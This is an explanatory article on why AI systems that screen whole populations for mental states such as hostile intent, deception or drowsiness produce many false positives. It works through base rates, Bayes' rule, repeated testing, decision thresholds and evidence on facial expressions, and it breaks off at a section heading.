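# False positives when AI screens whole populations for risky mental states

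## What it means to screen a population for a mental state

Mass screening for a mental state means testing everyone in a large group for a feeling, condition or intention that few of them have, with no prior reason to single anyone out. The group may be all the passengers at an airport, all the drivers in a haulage fleet or everyone within range of a street microphone. Software analyzes their faces, voices or bodily signals for signs of a target state, such as deception or drowsiness. When it detects those signs in someone, it flags them, and a person or machine then acts on the flag.

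Engineers call this kind of software emotion AI or affective computing. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology coined the second name in 1995. *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, in Scientific American, dates today's products to the early 2010s, when deep learning (training layered neural networks on many examples) made software far better at tasks like recognising faces. Companies and officials are still interested. Patent records show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta want to collect information on workers' emotions, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). Flock, a US surveillance company, trialled a feature that listened for screaming in public places but has withdrawn it, according to *In Light of Overwhelming Backlash, Flock Cancels Creepy Audio Surveillance Feature* (Wilkins,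 2026).

Most of the vocabulary of mass screening comes from medicine, which has long experience of it. *Screening programmes* (2020), a World Health Organization (WHO) guide for European policy-makers, compares screening to a sieve that roughly sorts people who probably have a condition from people who probably do not. The definition goes back to Wilson and Jungner, who in 1968 described screening for WHO as a quick test for apparently well people, one "not intended to be diagnostic". A doctor still has to examine anyone the test flags.

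WHO distinguishes screening from early diagnosis, in which doctors test people who already have symptoms. The same distinction applies to mental states. A psychiatrist assessing a patient who has asked for help, or a detective questioning a suspect, has some reason to think that this person may have the target state, but the operator of a mass screening system has no such reason for any particular person. Targeted screening falls between the two. The UK National Screening Committee's *Updated definition of targeted screening will help clarify remit* (2022) reserves the term for programmes among groups at above-average risk of a specific condition.

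Whether an instrument is fit for use can depend on whether the inquiry starts from a specific incident or from a whole population. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a study by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, cites the council's 2003 verdict on the polygraph, which records bodily arousal during questioning. The polygraph did better than chance at detecting specific incidents of deception, but the council judged it unacceptable for general screening.

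Some emotion-reading cameras are used to measure crowds, which is not screening in this sense. In February 2020 the Texas company Zenus pointed 24 cameras at visitors to a conference in Liverpool, and its software rated their "happiness" and "engagement" as they passed the displays. Zenus aggregates such readings over a crowd. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told Scientific American that this is the safer use, because a reading only somewhat better than chance becomes informative over many people. Screening flags individuals, so each error affects a particular person.

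Consent is another difference from medicine. Screening "should always be a personal choice", according to *NHS screening explained*, the British health service's public guidance, and people can decline at every later stage too. Passers-by have no such choice about a street microphone and may not know it is there. Wilson and Jungner also wanted an accepted treatment to exist before screening began. Clinicians can offer treatment for depression, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a hostile intention.

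### From a sensor reading to a future act

A camera cannot record an intention, so flagging a traveller as a likely attacker from video takes four inferences in a row. The software first infers something observable, such as a tightened jaw or a fast pulse, from changing patches of light and colour. It then infers an inner state from that sign, such as anger or plain arousal. Someone then has to infer an intention from the inner state, and a future act from the intention. Any of these inferences can fail while the other three hold.

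Software can fail to recognize even a smile. In 2020, Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues ran photographs of members of the US Congress through commercial image-recognition services. By the researchers' count, 86 percent of the men and 91 percent of the women were smiling. According to Scientific American, Google's service gave the "smile" label to more than 90 percent of the women but fewer than 25 percent of the men. The software made this error in detecting the expression, before anyone tried to infer an emotion from it.

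Inferring an inner state from behaviour has a different weakness, which the National Research Council calls "many-to-one". Different states, physical as well as psychological, can produce the same bodily pattern. A fidgeting passenger, for example, may have back pain. Barrett's complaint about the industry is that companies measure a movement, infer what it means psychologically, and then advertise the measurement and the inference as one thing.

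Correctly detecting a mental state does not reveal its cause. The National Research Council gives the examples of a person who is nervous because they are late or excited about meeting someone at the airport, and a traveller who lies about an itinerary to hide an affair. Software that detected the nerves and the lie perfectly would still be wrong to flag either person as a terrorist. People who intend harm also sometimes drop their plans, and some never had the means to carry them out. The council treats capability and intent as separate and holds that a real threat requires both.

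If each of the four inferences were right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, all four would be right about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are invented, and real errors are seldom independent, but the more inferences a conclusion depends on, the more reliable each one must be. Consistent with this, the council found in 2008 that scientific support was strongest for elementary states such as simple emotions and arousal, weak for deception, and "nonexistent" for terrorist intent.

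Some systems need only part of the chain. A drowsiness alarm assesses the driver's present condition without having to infer what the driver wants.

### Target states and the actions that follow

The main target states differ in the signal, in who receives the flag and in what that person does next.

| Target state | Typical signals | Who acts on the flag | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | Pulse, breathing, body heat, movement, voice pitch, blinking | Border guards, airport screeners, police | Questioning, a search, refusal of entry |
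| Deception | Face, voice and eye movements during an interview | Border guards, investigators, employers | A longer interview, refusal of entry or of a job |
| Anger or distress | Facial expression, shouting, screaming | Police, security guards, school staff | A conversation, a police visit |
| Drowsiness or impairment | Eyelids, gaze, head position | The driver, the fleet manager | A beep, an order to rest |
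| Depression or suicidal crisis | Speech, written messages, questionnaire answers, health records | Clinicians, counsellors, police | A conversation, a referral, a police welfare visit |

Hostile intent has attracted the most ambitious designs. Popular Science (2011) described the Future Attribute Screening Technology, a US Department of Homeland Security prototype that combined most of the signals in the first row to find what the department called "mal-intent". Later prototypes, AVATAR in the United States and iBorderCtrl in the European Union, aimed to detect deception in travellers automatically. Most of these systems have stayed experimental. Kühne and Paul (2024), in *Gut Feelings and Algorithms*, found that police officers and security screeners still make the judgements at German airports, while the automated systems remain in laboratories and field trials. Drowsiness detection is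 further along. Lorries already carry cameras whose software checks the driver's face for fatigue or lost concentration, according to InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

How much harm a mistake does depends mostly on the last column. A needless beep annoys a wakeful driver for a second, but a mistake by Flock's distress feature could have had much more serious consequences. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, told The Record that the feature might summon armed police "to every loud interaction happening on the street". Flock told its critics that the system "cannot understand speech" and processes only a rolling five-second window of sound, according to TechRadar's *Flock is pulling its plan to use its microphone network*. Those limits may reassure people about privacy, but software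 that ignores words has less information for distinguishing a cry for help from horseplay.

Even gentle actions can do harm. WHO reports that some people suffer anxiety, low mood or poor sleep for up to three years after a false alarm in medical screening, and follow-up examinations take up staff whom patients with symptoms are waiting to see. Most people in a screened population do not have the condition, so more people stand to be harmed than to benefit.

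### Four outcomes, and what "90 percent accurate" leaves out

Any test that either flags a person or does not has four possible outcomes. If 100 of the 1,000 people screened have the target state, the base rate, or the share of the screened population with that state, is 10 percent. A system might flag 90 of those 100 people and, by mistake, 90 of the other 900.

| | Has the target state | Does not have it | Total |
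|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 180 |
| No flag | 10 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures come straight out of the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the target state whom the system flags: 90 out of 100, or 90 percent.
- Specificity is the share of people without the target state whom the system leaves unflagged: 810 out of 900, also 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent is the false positive rate.
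- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the target state: 90 out of 180, or 50 percent.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, among people whose state is already known. A guard or nurse who receives a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is calculated along the top row. In this example it is 50%, so half the flags are wrong.

Yet the system is "90 percent accurate" in the ordinary sense, because it is right about 900 people out of 1,000 (90 + 810). A system that finds only 20 of the 100 and wrongly flags 20 others is also 90 percent accurate (20 + 880). A system that never flags anybody has the same accuracy, since 900 of the 1,000 do not have the target state, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish a useful detector from a poor one or from one that detects nothing.

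The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the target state is among the people tested. Developers often test a system on equal numbers of people with and without the target state. With 500 of each, the same sensitivity and specificity give 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90 percent of flags are correct. When the same software screens the population in the table, the share falls to 50 percent. It falls much further when the target state is rare, as hostile intent is among air passengers.

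It also matters what the developer counted as correct. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reported from a Beijing police exhibition that the camera maker Tiandy called its readings of heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs more than 90 percent accurate. That figure covers only the start of the chain, not anyone's state of mind. Developers usually train emotion-reading software on pictures that paid workers have labelled "happy" or "angry", so a high score may mean only that the software agrees with the labellers. To fill in the table properly, a tester needs ground truth, which is independent evidence of who had the target state.

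Operators can shift the balance between the two kinds of error, because most systems produce a score and flag people who score above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold finds more of the people who have the target state but also flags more people who do not. WHO notes that some medical programmes accept many false positives at the first test because a second, highly specific test will clear them. This is the best defence of an error-prone screen, but it works only where a good second test exists, such as a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram. No comparable test exists for hostile intent. A search may turn up a weapon, but finding none proves little about what the person intends. The National Research Council held that behavioural and physiological monitoring should serve at most as a preliminary step before further investigation, and in 2008 its committee could not agree that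 any of the techniques was ready even for that.

### When a flag is good enough to act on

How high the positive predictive value needs to be depends on the purpose of the screening. Let *B* be the good done by acting on someone who has the target state, *H* the harm done by acting on someone who does not, and *p* the positive predictive value. Acting on flags does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*).

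If a beep that wakes a drowsy driver does 99 times as much good as a needless beep does harm, the alarm is worth having when more than 1 percent of its beeps are right, at least until drivers tire of it and start ignoring it. If a needless police visit does as much harm as a needed one does good, more than half the flags must be right, and the system in the table, at exactly 50 percent, falls just short. Some people reject this kind of weighing altogether, including those who hold the deontological view, mentioned in WHO's guide, that harming healthy people is wrong even if others benefit. They will want a stricter rule for searches and forced interventions than the formula gives.

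The evidence must therefore show whether a flag makes the target state probable enough to justify the specific action that follows. This requires sensitivity and specificity measured in conditions like those of real use, a base rate for the population actually screened, and ground truth for all three. These are hard to obtain for some target states. The National Research Council observed that ground truth is rarely available in the search for terrorists, largely because terrorists are so rare. RAND's *Using Behavioral Indicators to Help Detect Potential Violent Acts* was more optimistic and judged that behavioural signs already had value as one part of a system for detecting attacks, but it also found that researchers had done little to quantify that value.

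## The arithmetic of false alarms when the state is rare

Three numbers determine what share of a system's flags are right: the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. Call them *r*, *s* and *q*. When a system screens *N* people, *N* × *r* of them have the target state. It flags a fraction *s* of those, which makes *N* × *r* × *s* true flags. The other *N* × (1 − *r*) people do not have the state, and it flags a fraction *q* of them, which makes *N* × (1 − *r*) × *q* false flags. The positive predictive value, *p*, is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels out:

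*p* = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*q*)

This is Bayes' rule. Because *N* cancels out, screening ten times as many people produces ten times as many mistakes but does not change the share of flags that are correct.

The rule is easier to use in odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one person with the target state for every nine without it. Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (*s* / *q*)

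The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a flag occurs in people with the target state than in people without it. The earlier example system, with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, has a likelihood ratio of 9. A flag is equally strong evidence in the screened population and the evenly split test sample, but the starting odds differ, so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1 in the screened population and from 1:1 to 9:1 in the test sample.

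When the state is rare, an innocent person can have a one in a thousand chance of being flagged while a flagged person is almost certainly innocent. Yet people often quote a tiny false positive rate as if it settled the matter. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) identifies this as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person is flagged with the chance that a flagged person is innocent.

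### A hundred people in a million

Suppose a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 in 10,000 has the target state.

| | Has the target state | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| No flag | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 0.18 percent. The equivalent calculation in odds is 1 to 9,999 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 18, which gives about 1 to 555. A flagged person is about 18 times as likely to have the target state as someone picked at random, but the probability is still small because the state is so rare.

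Better sensitivity hardly helps. A system that found all 100 people would still flag the same 49,995 others, and the predictive value would rise only to 0.20 percent. The false positive rate has to fall. At 99 percent specificity, about 0.9 percent of flags are right, and at 99.9 percent, about 8 percent are. For half of them to be right, the system can wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 999,900 people without the state, which means a specificity of about 99.991 percent.

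It is also hard to prove that a system is that good. If a developer tests *n* people without the target state and gets no false flags, a rule of thumb puts the false positive rate below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.009 percent would therefore require testing about 33,000 such people without a single false flag. A trial with a few hundred volunteers cannot distinguish a specificity of 99.991 percent from one of 99.5 percent.

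In the next table, sensitivity stays at 90 percent and specificity at 95 percent, and only the base rate changes. The last column gives the specificity needed for half the flags to be right.

| Base rate | True flags per million screened | False flags per million screened | Share of flags that are right | Specificity needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 90% |
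| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 99.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 99.91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% | 99.991% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 50,000 | 0.018% | 99.9991% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 50,000 | 0.0018% | 99.99991% |

Once the state is rare, each tenfold fall in the base rate cuts the share of flags that are correct about tenfold, while the number of false flags barely changes. False flags can outnumber true ones even at base rates well above the lowest in the table. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) applied Bayes' rule to iBorderCtrl, assuming that 5 percent of travellers lie, and found about six false flags for every true one.

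An operator cannot infer the base rate from the number of flags either. If errors are independent from person to person, the number of false flags per million people varies by chance from one run to the next, with a standard deviation of about 218. An extra 90 true flags would be too few to stand out from that variation. The operator could hardly tell a system that was catching 90 dangerous people from one with nobody to catch, unless someone followed up the flags to find out which were true.

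### Drunk drivers and spies

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), faces this arithmetic in practice. Under a 2021 law, it must require new cars to detect an impaired driver passively, with no action by the driver, and then prevent or limit driving. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), NHTSA's February report to Congress, gives the error rate as one reason the agency has not yet issued the rule.

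The report cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, the base rate is about 0.056 percent, or one trip in 1,800. If every car had a detector with 99.9 percent sensitivity and specificity, the detectors would correctly flag about 126.9 million impaired trips and miss about 127,000. They would also flag 0.1 percent of the 226.9 billion sober trips, or about 227 million. Only 36 percent of the flags would be correct. A sober driver who makes three trips a day would be falsely flagged about once a year.

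NHTSA's own estimate is lower. It writes that 99.9 percent accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed, but it does not show how it calculated that range. The difference between the estimates matters little in practice, because the agency knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to 99.9 percent accuracy. At 99 percent, the trip figures give about 2.3 billion false flags a year, and only about 5 percent of all flags would be correct.

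Changing the threshold does not remove the problem. The best-known demonstration is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which considered screening staff at US nuclear weapons laboratories. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought no real polygraph would reach. The index combines performance at every threshold into one number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

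| Threshold | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch 80 percent of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Middle, to catch 50 percent | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| High, to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

Raising the threshold makes each flag much stronger evidence, increasing the likelihood ratio from about 5 at the low setting to about 51 at the high one. The high setting classifies 99.5 percent of employees correctly, yet 39 of the 41 employees it flags are loyal, and it misses eight of the ten spies.

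The National Research Council then applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the low threshold, the test flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83 percent of flags are right. In the council's calculations, the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold. For a given test and threshold, the number of false flags per true one is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is a spy than when one suspect in two is guilty. A test's good record in police investigations is therefore not a reason to screen a workforce with it.

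When the state is rare, passing the test also provides almost no reassurance. An employee in the council's example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test and about a 1 in 1,245 chance after passing at the high threshold. Yet the council found a widespread belief among officials in several federal agencies that someone who passes has been "cleared". It calculated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have passed three such tests in 15 years. Officials who relax other precautions because everyone has passed may be worse off than if they had never screened anyone.

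All these calculations need a base rate, and nobody knows the base rate for security threats. The council could offer only rough bounds, such as one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. A tenfold error in the base rate causes about a tenfold error in the predictive value. But this uncertainty does not make the screen useful in practice, because even if there were ten times as many spies as known cases suggest, the base rate in that example would be only 1 in 10,000.

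### Screening every day, and on many signals

The calculations so far assume that each person is screened once, but a camera in a cab or an office screens the same people every working day. If the false positive rate is 1 percent a day and errors are independent from day to day, a person without the target state has about an 8 percent chance (0.99^250) of getting through 250 working days without a flag. Among 1,000 such workers, about 919 would receive at least one false flag in the year, and together they would receive about 2,500.

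Errors are often not independent, because a trait that triggers a false flag on Monday, perhaps a drooping eyelid or a stammer, is still there on Tuesday. In the extreme case, the software wrongly flags the same 1 percent of workers every day. There are still 2,500 false flags, but 10 people receive all of them, 250 each. This is better for the other 990 workers and far worse for the 10, whose managers will see what looks like overwhelming evidence. An audit that reported only the daily false positive rate could not show whether the flags were spread across the workforce or concentrated on the same few people.

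Real figures from repeated medical screening fall between these extremes. In the mammography programme studied in *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, 4.1 percent of women had a false positive at the first visit. If that rate had applied independently at every visit, 34 percent would have had one by the tenth. The actual figure was 18.2 percent, because the rate at later visits was about half as high or less. Over ten visits, 45.2 percent of women with a history of a lump had a false positive, compared with 17.2 percent of those without. According to *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, there is evidence that people who have had a false positive are less likely to attend later screenings.

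An operator might respond by acting only on people flagged repeatedly. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes rules of this kind, which count a person as positive after at least *k* positive tests out of *n*. These rules work very well when errors are independent. If the office system requires flags on at least 10 of the 250 days, only about one innocent worker in 4,000 meets the condition by chance. But if errors recur in the same people, the rule selects the innocent people whom the system repeatedly misjudges. The worker with the drooping eyelid, for example, reaches 10 flags within two weeks.

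A system that watches many signals at once can also produce many false alarms. Pollanen considers one that monitors 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, such as places visited or purchases made, each of which matches a suspicious profile in 0.5 percent of innocent people. The system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person has five matches on average, and the chance of 15 or more is about 0.0226 percent, which gives about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is far smaller, about 3 in 10^35, but any 15 of the 1,000 will trigger a flag, and there are an enormous number of ways to choose 15.

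The number climbs steeply as the operator adds data. If the system goes from 1,000 attributes to 2,000 and keeps the threshold at 15, the average innocent person has ten matches and, by the same formula, about 83,000 people in the million reach the threshold. Correlation between attributes raises the number further. A person who visits one flagged street probably visits the next one too, so matches cluster, and more innocent people reach the threshold than a calculation that assumes independence predicts.

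Pollanen overstates the case in concluding that beyond a certain scale, failure is mathematically inevitable and no adjustment of the threshold can prevent it. For much of the analysis, Pollanen counts a system as having failed once it is likely to flag even one innocent person, a standard that no mass screening programme in medicine would meet. Adjusting the threshold can also help a good deal. In the example with 2,000 attributes, raising it from 15 to 25 cuts false alerts from 83,000 to about 47. Pollanen's model of sensitivity implies that the share of flags that are correct approaches 100 percent as the threshold rises, though by then the system flags almost nobody. The mathematics does show that adding signals under a fixed threshold can ruin a system that used to work. How often this happens in practice is unknown, since Pollanen had no data from operating surveillance systems.

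### Checking twice, and screening fewer people

Defenders of mass screening reasonably reply that nobody proposes to arrest people on a single flag, and that a second check follows. If the two checks make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply in the odds form of Bayes' rule.

Suppose the 50,085 people flagged in the million-person example take a second test, also with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. It would flag 81 of the 90 true cases and about 2,500 of the 49,995 false ones, so 3.1 percent of those still flagged would have the target state. That figure rises to 37 percent after a third independent test and 91 percent after a fourth. But each test misses 10 percent of the true cases that reach it, so after four tests, 34 of the original 100 have been missed. Four different tests of this quality, with unrelated errors, would make a usable system, but nobody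 has four such tests for hostile intent.

The benefit of a second test depends on its errors being independent of the first test's. Suppose the second test wrongly flags 50 percent of the people whom the first wrongly flagged, instead of 5 percent, because a passenger whose back pain made him fidget in front of one camera also fidgets in front of the next. The second test then leaves about 25,000 false flags, and the predictive value rises from 0.18 percent to only 0.32 percent. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that in medical screening, repeating the same test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person reading it, may add no independent observation, and it recommends using a different kind of test the second time.

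A human reviewer is a different kind of test only if they judge independently of the software. The National Research Council noted that polygraph examiners who see a colleague's verdict before giving their own will agree more often and probably be less accurate. A border guard who learns that the software has flagged a traveller is in the same position. Review also takes time. Interviewing each of the 50,085 flagged people for ten minutes would take more than 8,300 hours, and the interviewers might not recognise the 90 who were correctly flagged.

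Adding a second check works when it is much better than the first. In the mammography study, 18.2 percent of women had a false positive test over ten visits, but only 1.5 percent had a false positive referral. The council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. The alternative was a full security investigation of each flagged employee, which is slow and expensive. An agency that wants fewer investigations has to raise the threshold for flagging employees, which lets more spies through.

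Another answer is to screen only a selected group. Suppose good intelligence picks out 10,000 of the million people, and this group contains 50 of the 100 who have the target state. The base rate in the group is 1 in 200. The same software now gives 45 true flags and about 498 false ones, so 8.3 percent of flags are right instead of 0.18 percent, and there are 99 percent fewer false flags. But the screen misses 55 of the 100 people, 50 of whom were never in the group. Most operators would probably accept that tradeoff, but the intelligence contributes more to the result than the software does. Selecting the group raises the odds that a person has the state about 50-fold, and a flag from the software raises them another 18-fold.

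This works only if the selection uses information that the software does not. If guards pick out nervous-looking passengers and then screen them with a nervousness detector, they count the same evidence twice. Heavier surveillance of a group also doesn't show that the group is more dangerous. In one of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, but the residents of one are four times as likely to match any given attribute because the authorities watch it more closely. The more closely watched neighbourhood gets about 32,300 false alerts and the other about 1,400. Anyone who took those alerts as evidence of a higher base rate would watch that neighbourhood even more closely.

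"Higher risk" can mean that someone would do more damage as a spy or that they are more likely to be one. A commission on FBI security led by William Webster, a former director of the bureau, recommended polygraphs only for staff who could pose the greatest risk to national security, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The council objected that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives but not the chance that a given loyal employee fails. These staff have access to the most damaging secrets, which makes catching a spy among them more valuable but doesn't make any of them more likely to be a spy. The council's example of a group with a higher base rate was the detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, a sizeable proportion of whom may have belonged to Al Qaeda. Interrogators could also ask them about details that only members would know,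 such as the layout of training camps.

### When a mostly wrong flag is worth acting on

A low predictive value does not by itself make a system useless. If *B* is the net benefit of acting on a true flag and *H* the harm of acting on a false one, the rule given earlier is to act when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Doctors use the same rule, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives for the decision to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. The rule can also be used to infer how people weigh the two kinds of error from the risk at which they would act. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent, but not if it were lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* notes that, in general, the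 more effective the treatment, the lower the probability at which it is worth giving. If an operator can do nothing useful for the people a system correctly flags, *B* is close to zero and no realistic accuracy will justify acting.

In odds the rule is that *p* / (1 − *p*) must exceed *H* / *B*. Combining this with Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence that a system needs before its flags are worth acting on:

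likelihood ratio > (*H* / *B*) × (1 − *r*) / *r*

The drowsiness beep's benefit was 99 times its harm, which set the bar at 1 percent. If the driver is drowsy at one check in 500, the required likelihood ratio is 499 / 99, or about 5. A system with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity has a ratio of 18, so it is worth having even though only about 3.5 percent of its beeps are right. But besides the harm they do when they sound, false beeps can make true ones less effective. If the driver gets so used to false beeps that he ignores nine in ten beeps, the benefit *B* falls to a tenth, the required ratio rises to about 50, and the same system is no longer good enough.

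A car that will not start is more serious, but NHTSA's figures allow a rough estimate of whether the lock is worthwhile. The agency estimates that deaths in alcohol-impairment crashes cost society about $165 billion in 2023. Dividing that by 127 million impaired episodes gives about $1,300 per episode, which is *B* if a locked ignition reliably ends the trip. At 99.9 percent sensitivity and specificity there are 0.56 true flags for each false one, so the lock does more good than harm if the average wrongful lockout costs a sober driver less than about $725. Most would cost far less, though a few would strand someone on the way to hospital. At 99 percent accuracy the break-even figure drops to about $70, and the case for the lock becomes doubtful. The estimate is crude because it mixes years, leaves out injuries and ignores drunk drivers who borrow another car. It does show that 227 million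 false flags a year do not automatically rule out screening when the action is a delay and the danger is large and well measured.

Detention is much harder to justify. In the million-person example there are about 555 false flags for each true one, so detaining everyone flagged makes sense only if catching one person with hostile intent does more than 555 times as much good as detaining an innocent person does harm. Some people will say it obviously does, because a bomb can kill hundreds. If they put the ratio at 1,000, the predictive value has to be above only about 0.1 percent, and in this example it is 0.18 percent.

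But *B* is the benefit of detaining a person who has the target state, and many people with a hostile intent would never have acted on it, or would try again after their release. If detention prevents an attack in one case out of ten, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 100, and the share of flagged people who must have the target state rises to 1 percent, more than five times the system's actual share. The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is also too high for attackers among airline passengers. At one in a million, the ratio would have to exceed 55,000 to justify detention. The argument for detention depends on the base rate and the benefit, and nobody has measured either.

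The National Research Council ran into the same difficulty with spies. The damage an undetected spy does ranges from virtually nothing to enormous, and many of the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell some secrets. A count of false flags also understates the harm they do. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and the Webster commission called the effect on morale devastating. The council advised against settling the policy with a single cost-benefit figure, because the data were too weak and no scientific scale exists for weighing ruined careers against stolen secrets. The rule is still helpful when used more modestly, because anyone who wants to detain people on a flag must then state how much good they think each correct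 detention does.

Screening can also do good without detecting anyone. The council thought polygraph tests probably deterred some spies and drew out some confessions, whether or not the machine worked. It cited an experiment in which 13 of 20 students admitted having been given test answers in advance when they were wired to a fake lie detector, compared with 1 of 20 who were simply asked. This benefit depends on people knowing about the test and believing in it, so a hidden camera that reads faces in a crowd deters nobody. A test with no accuracy would deter people as well as an accurate one for as long as they trusted it.

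Finally, the formula compares acting with doing nothing, but an operator usually has other choices. The council wanted any polygraph programme judged against alternatives such as an interview without the machine or a more thorough background check. An airport might be able to talk to a flagged passenger for two minutes instead of detaining them, in which case *B* for detention should count only the extra good it does beyond that conversation. If the conversation would have caught most of the same people, detention adds little benefit but does the same harm to the other 555.

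## Controlled studies of how well faces track emotion

Most of the sensitivities and false positive rates used so far were assumptions. For software that reads faces, the real figures depend first on how reliably people's faces show emotion, because no program can find anger in a face that doesn't show it. Psychologists have often measured what share of angry people scowl, but seldom what share of people who aren't angry do, and both numbers are required to calculate a likelihood ratio.

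### The theory behind the software

Many developers of emotion-reading software start from what Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call the common view. It holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own pattern of facial muscle movements. Each pattern is supposed to appear often enough with its emotion, and rarely enough otherwise, for an observer to infer the emotion from the face. Microsoft once advertised its emotion-reading service by saying that emotions are "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". The FBI and the US Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, trained agents to look for the same patterns in order to catch terrorists.

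The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, who in 1872 drew on photographs by the French physician Duchenne. Duchenne had used electricity to move people's facial muscles. The American psychologist Paul Ekman turned the idea into a research programme. According to Boston Magazine's *About Face*, he travelled the world in the 1960s with photographs of faces showing six emotions, to test whether people everywhere express emotion in the same way, and came home convinced that they do.

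Ekman's basic-emotion theory has since become less strict. In its original form, according to *Facial Expressions of Emotion*, the supplement to the 2019 review, each basic emotion spontaneously produces its own universal face, and any departure comes from something outside the emotion, such as a social rule about hiding anger from the boss. The revised form allows faces to vary around a typical example, as long as they resemble it enough to be recognisable. In *Debate*, the psychologists Keltner and Cordaro go further and accept that "there are emotions that do not have distinct facial expressions". They also count the voice, gaze, posture and touch as signals.

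Screening by face alone depends on something close to the original claim, that an emotion produces much the same expression in different situations. Barrett's theory of constructed emotion predicts that expressions vary a great deal with the situation, so she has a stake in this dispute, as Ekman's colleagues do.

### The tests in the 2019 review

Barrett wrote the review with the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, the computer scientists Stacy Marsella and Aleix Martinez, and the psychologist Seth Pollak. They examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Adolphs and Pollak had published studies that assumed the common view, and the review lists those studies among its examples of the problem.

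The five set four tests that a facial configuration must pass before anyone can infer an emotion from it:

- Reliability: people make the face often when they have the emotion. In screening terms this is sensitivity.
- Specificity: people rarely make the face when they do not have the emotion. The word means the same here as in medical testing.
- Generalizability: both results hold up in other experiments, in everyday life and in other populations.
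- Validity: independent evidence shows that the person really has the emotion. This is the problem of ground truth.

The thresholds for judging this evidence come from earlier researchers, including Keltner. A rate of 70 to 90 percent counts as strong evidence for the common view that faces reliably show emotion, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak. These thresholds suit a debate about human nature better than screening at a checkpoint. A specificity of 70 percent would count as strong evidence, yet a screen with that specificity would flag three in ten people without the target state.

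Even specialists can easily confuse sensitivity, the probability that an angry person is scowling, with positive predictive value, the probability that a scowling person is angry. A diagram in the review gives the definition of sensitivity for positive predictive value.

Researchers almost never test whether their measure of what participants feel is valid. Most treat the participant's own report as ground truth or assume that a film clip or electric shock produces the intended emotion. No bodily measure identifies anger independently of such judgements, so every figure below has this weakness.

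### How often people make the predicted face

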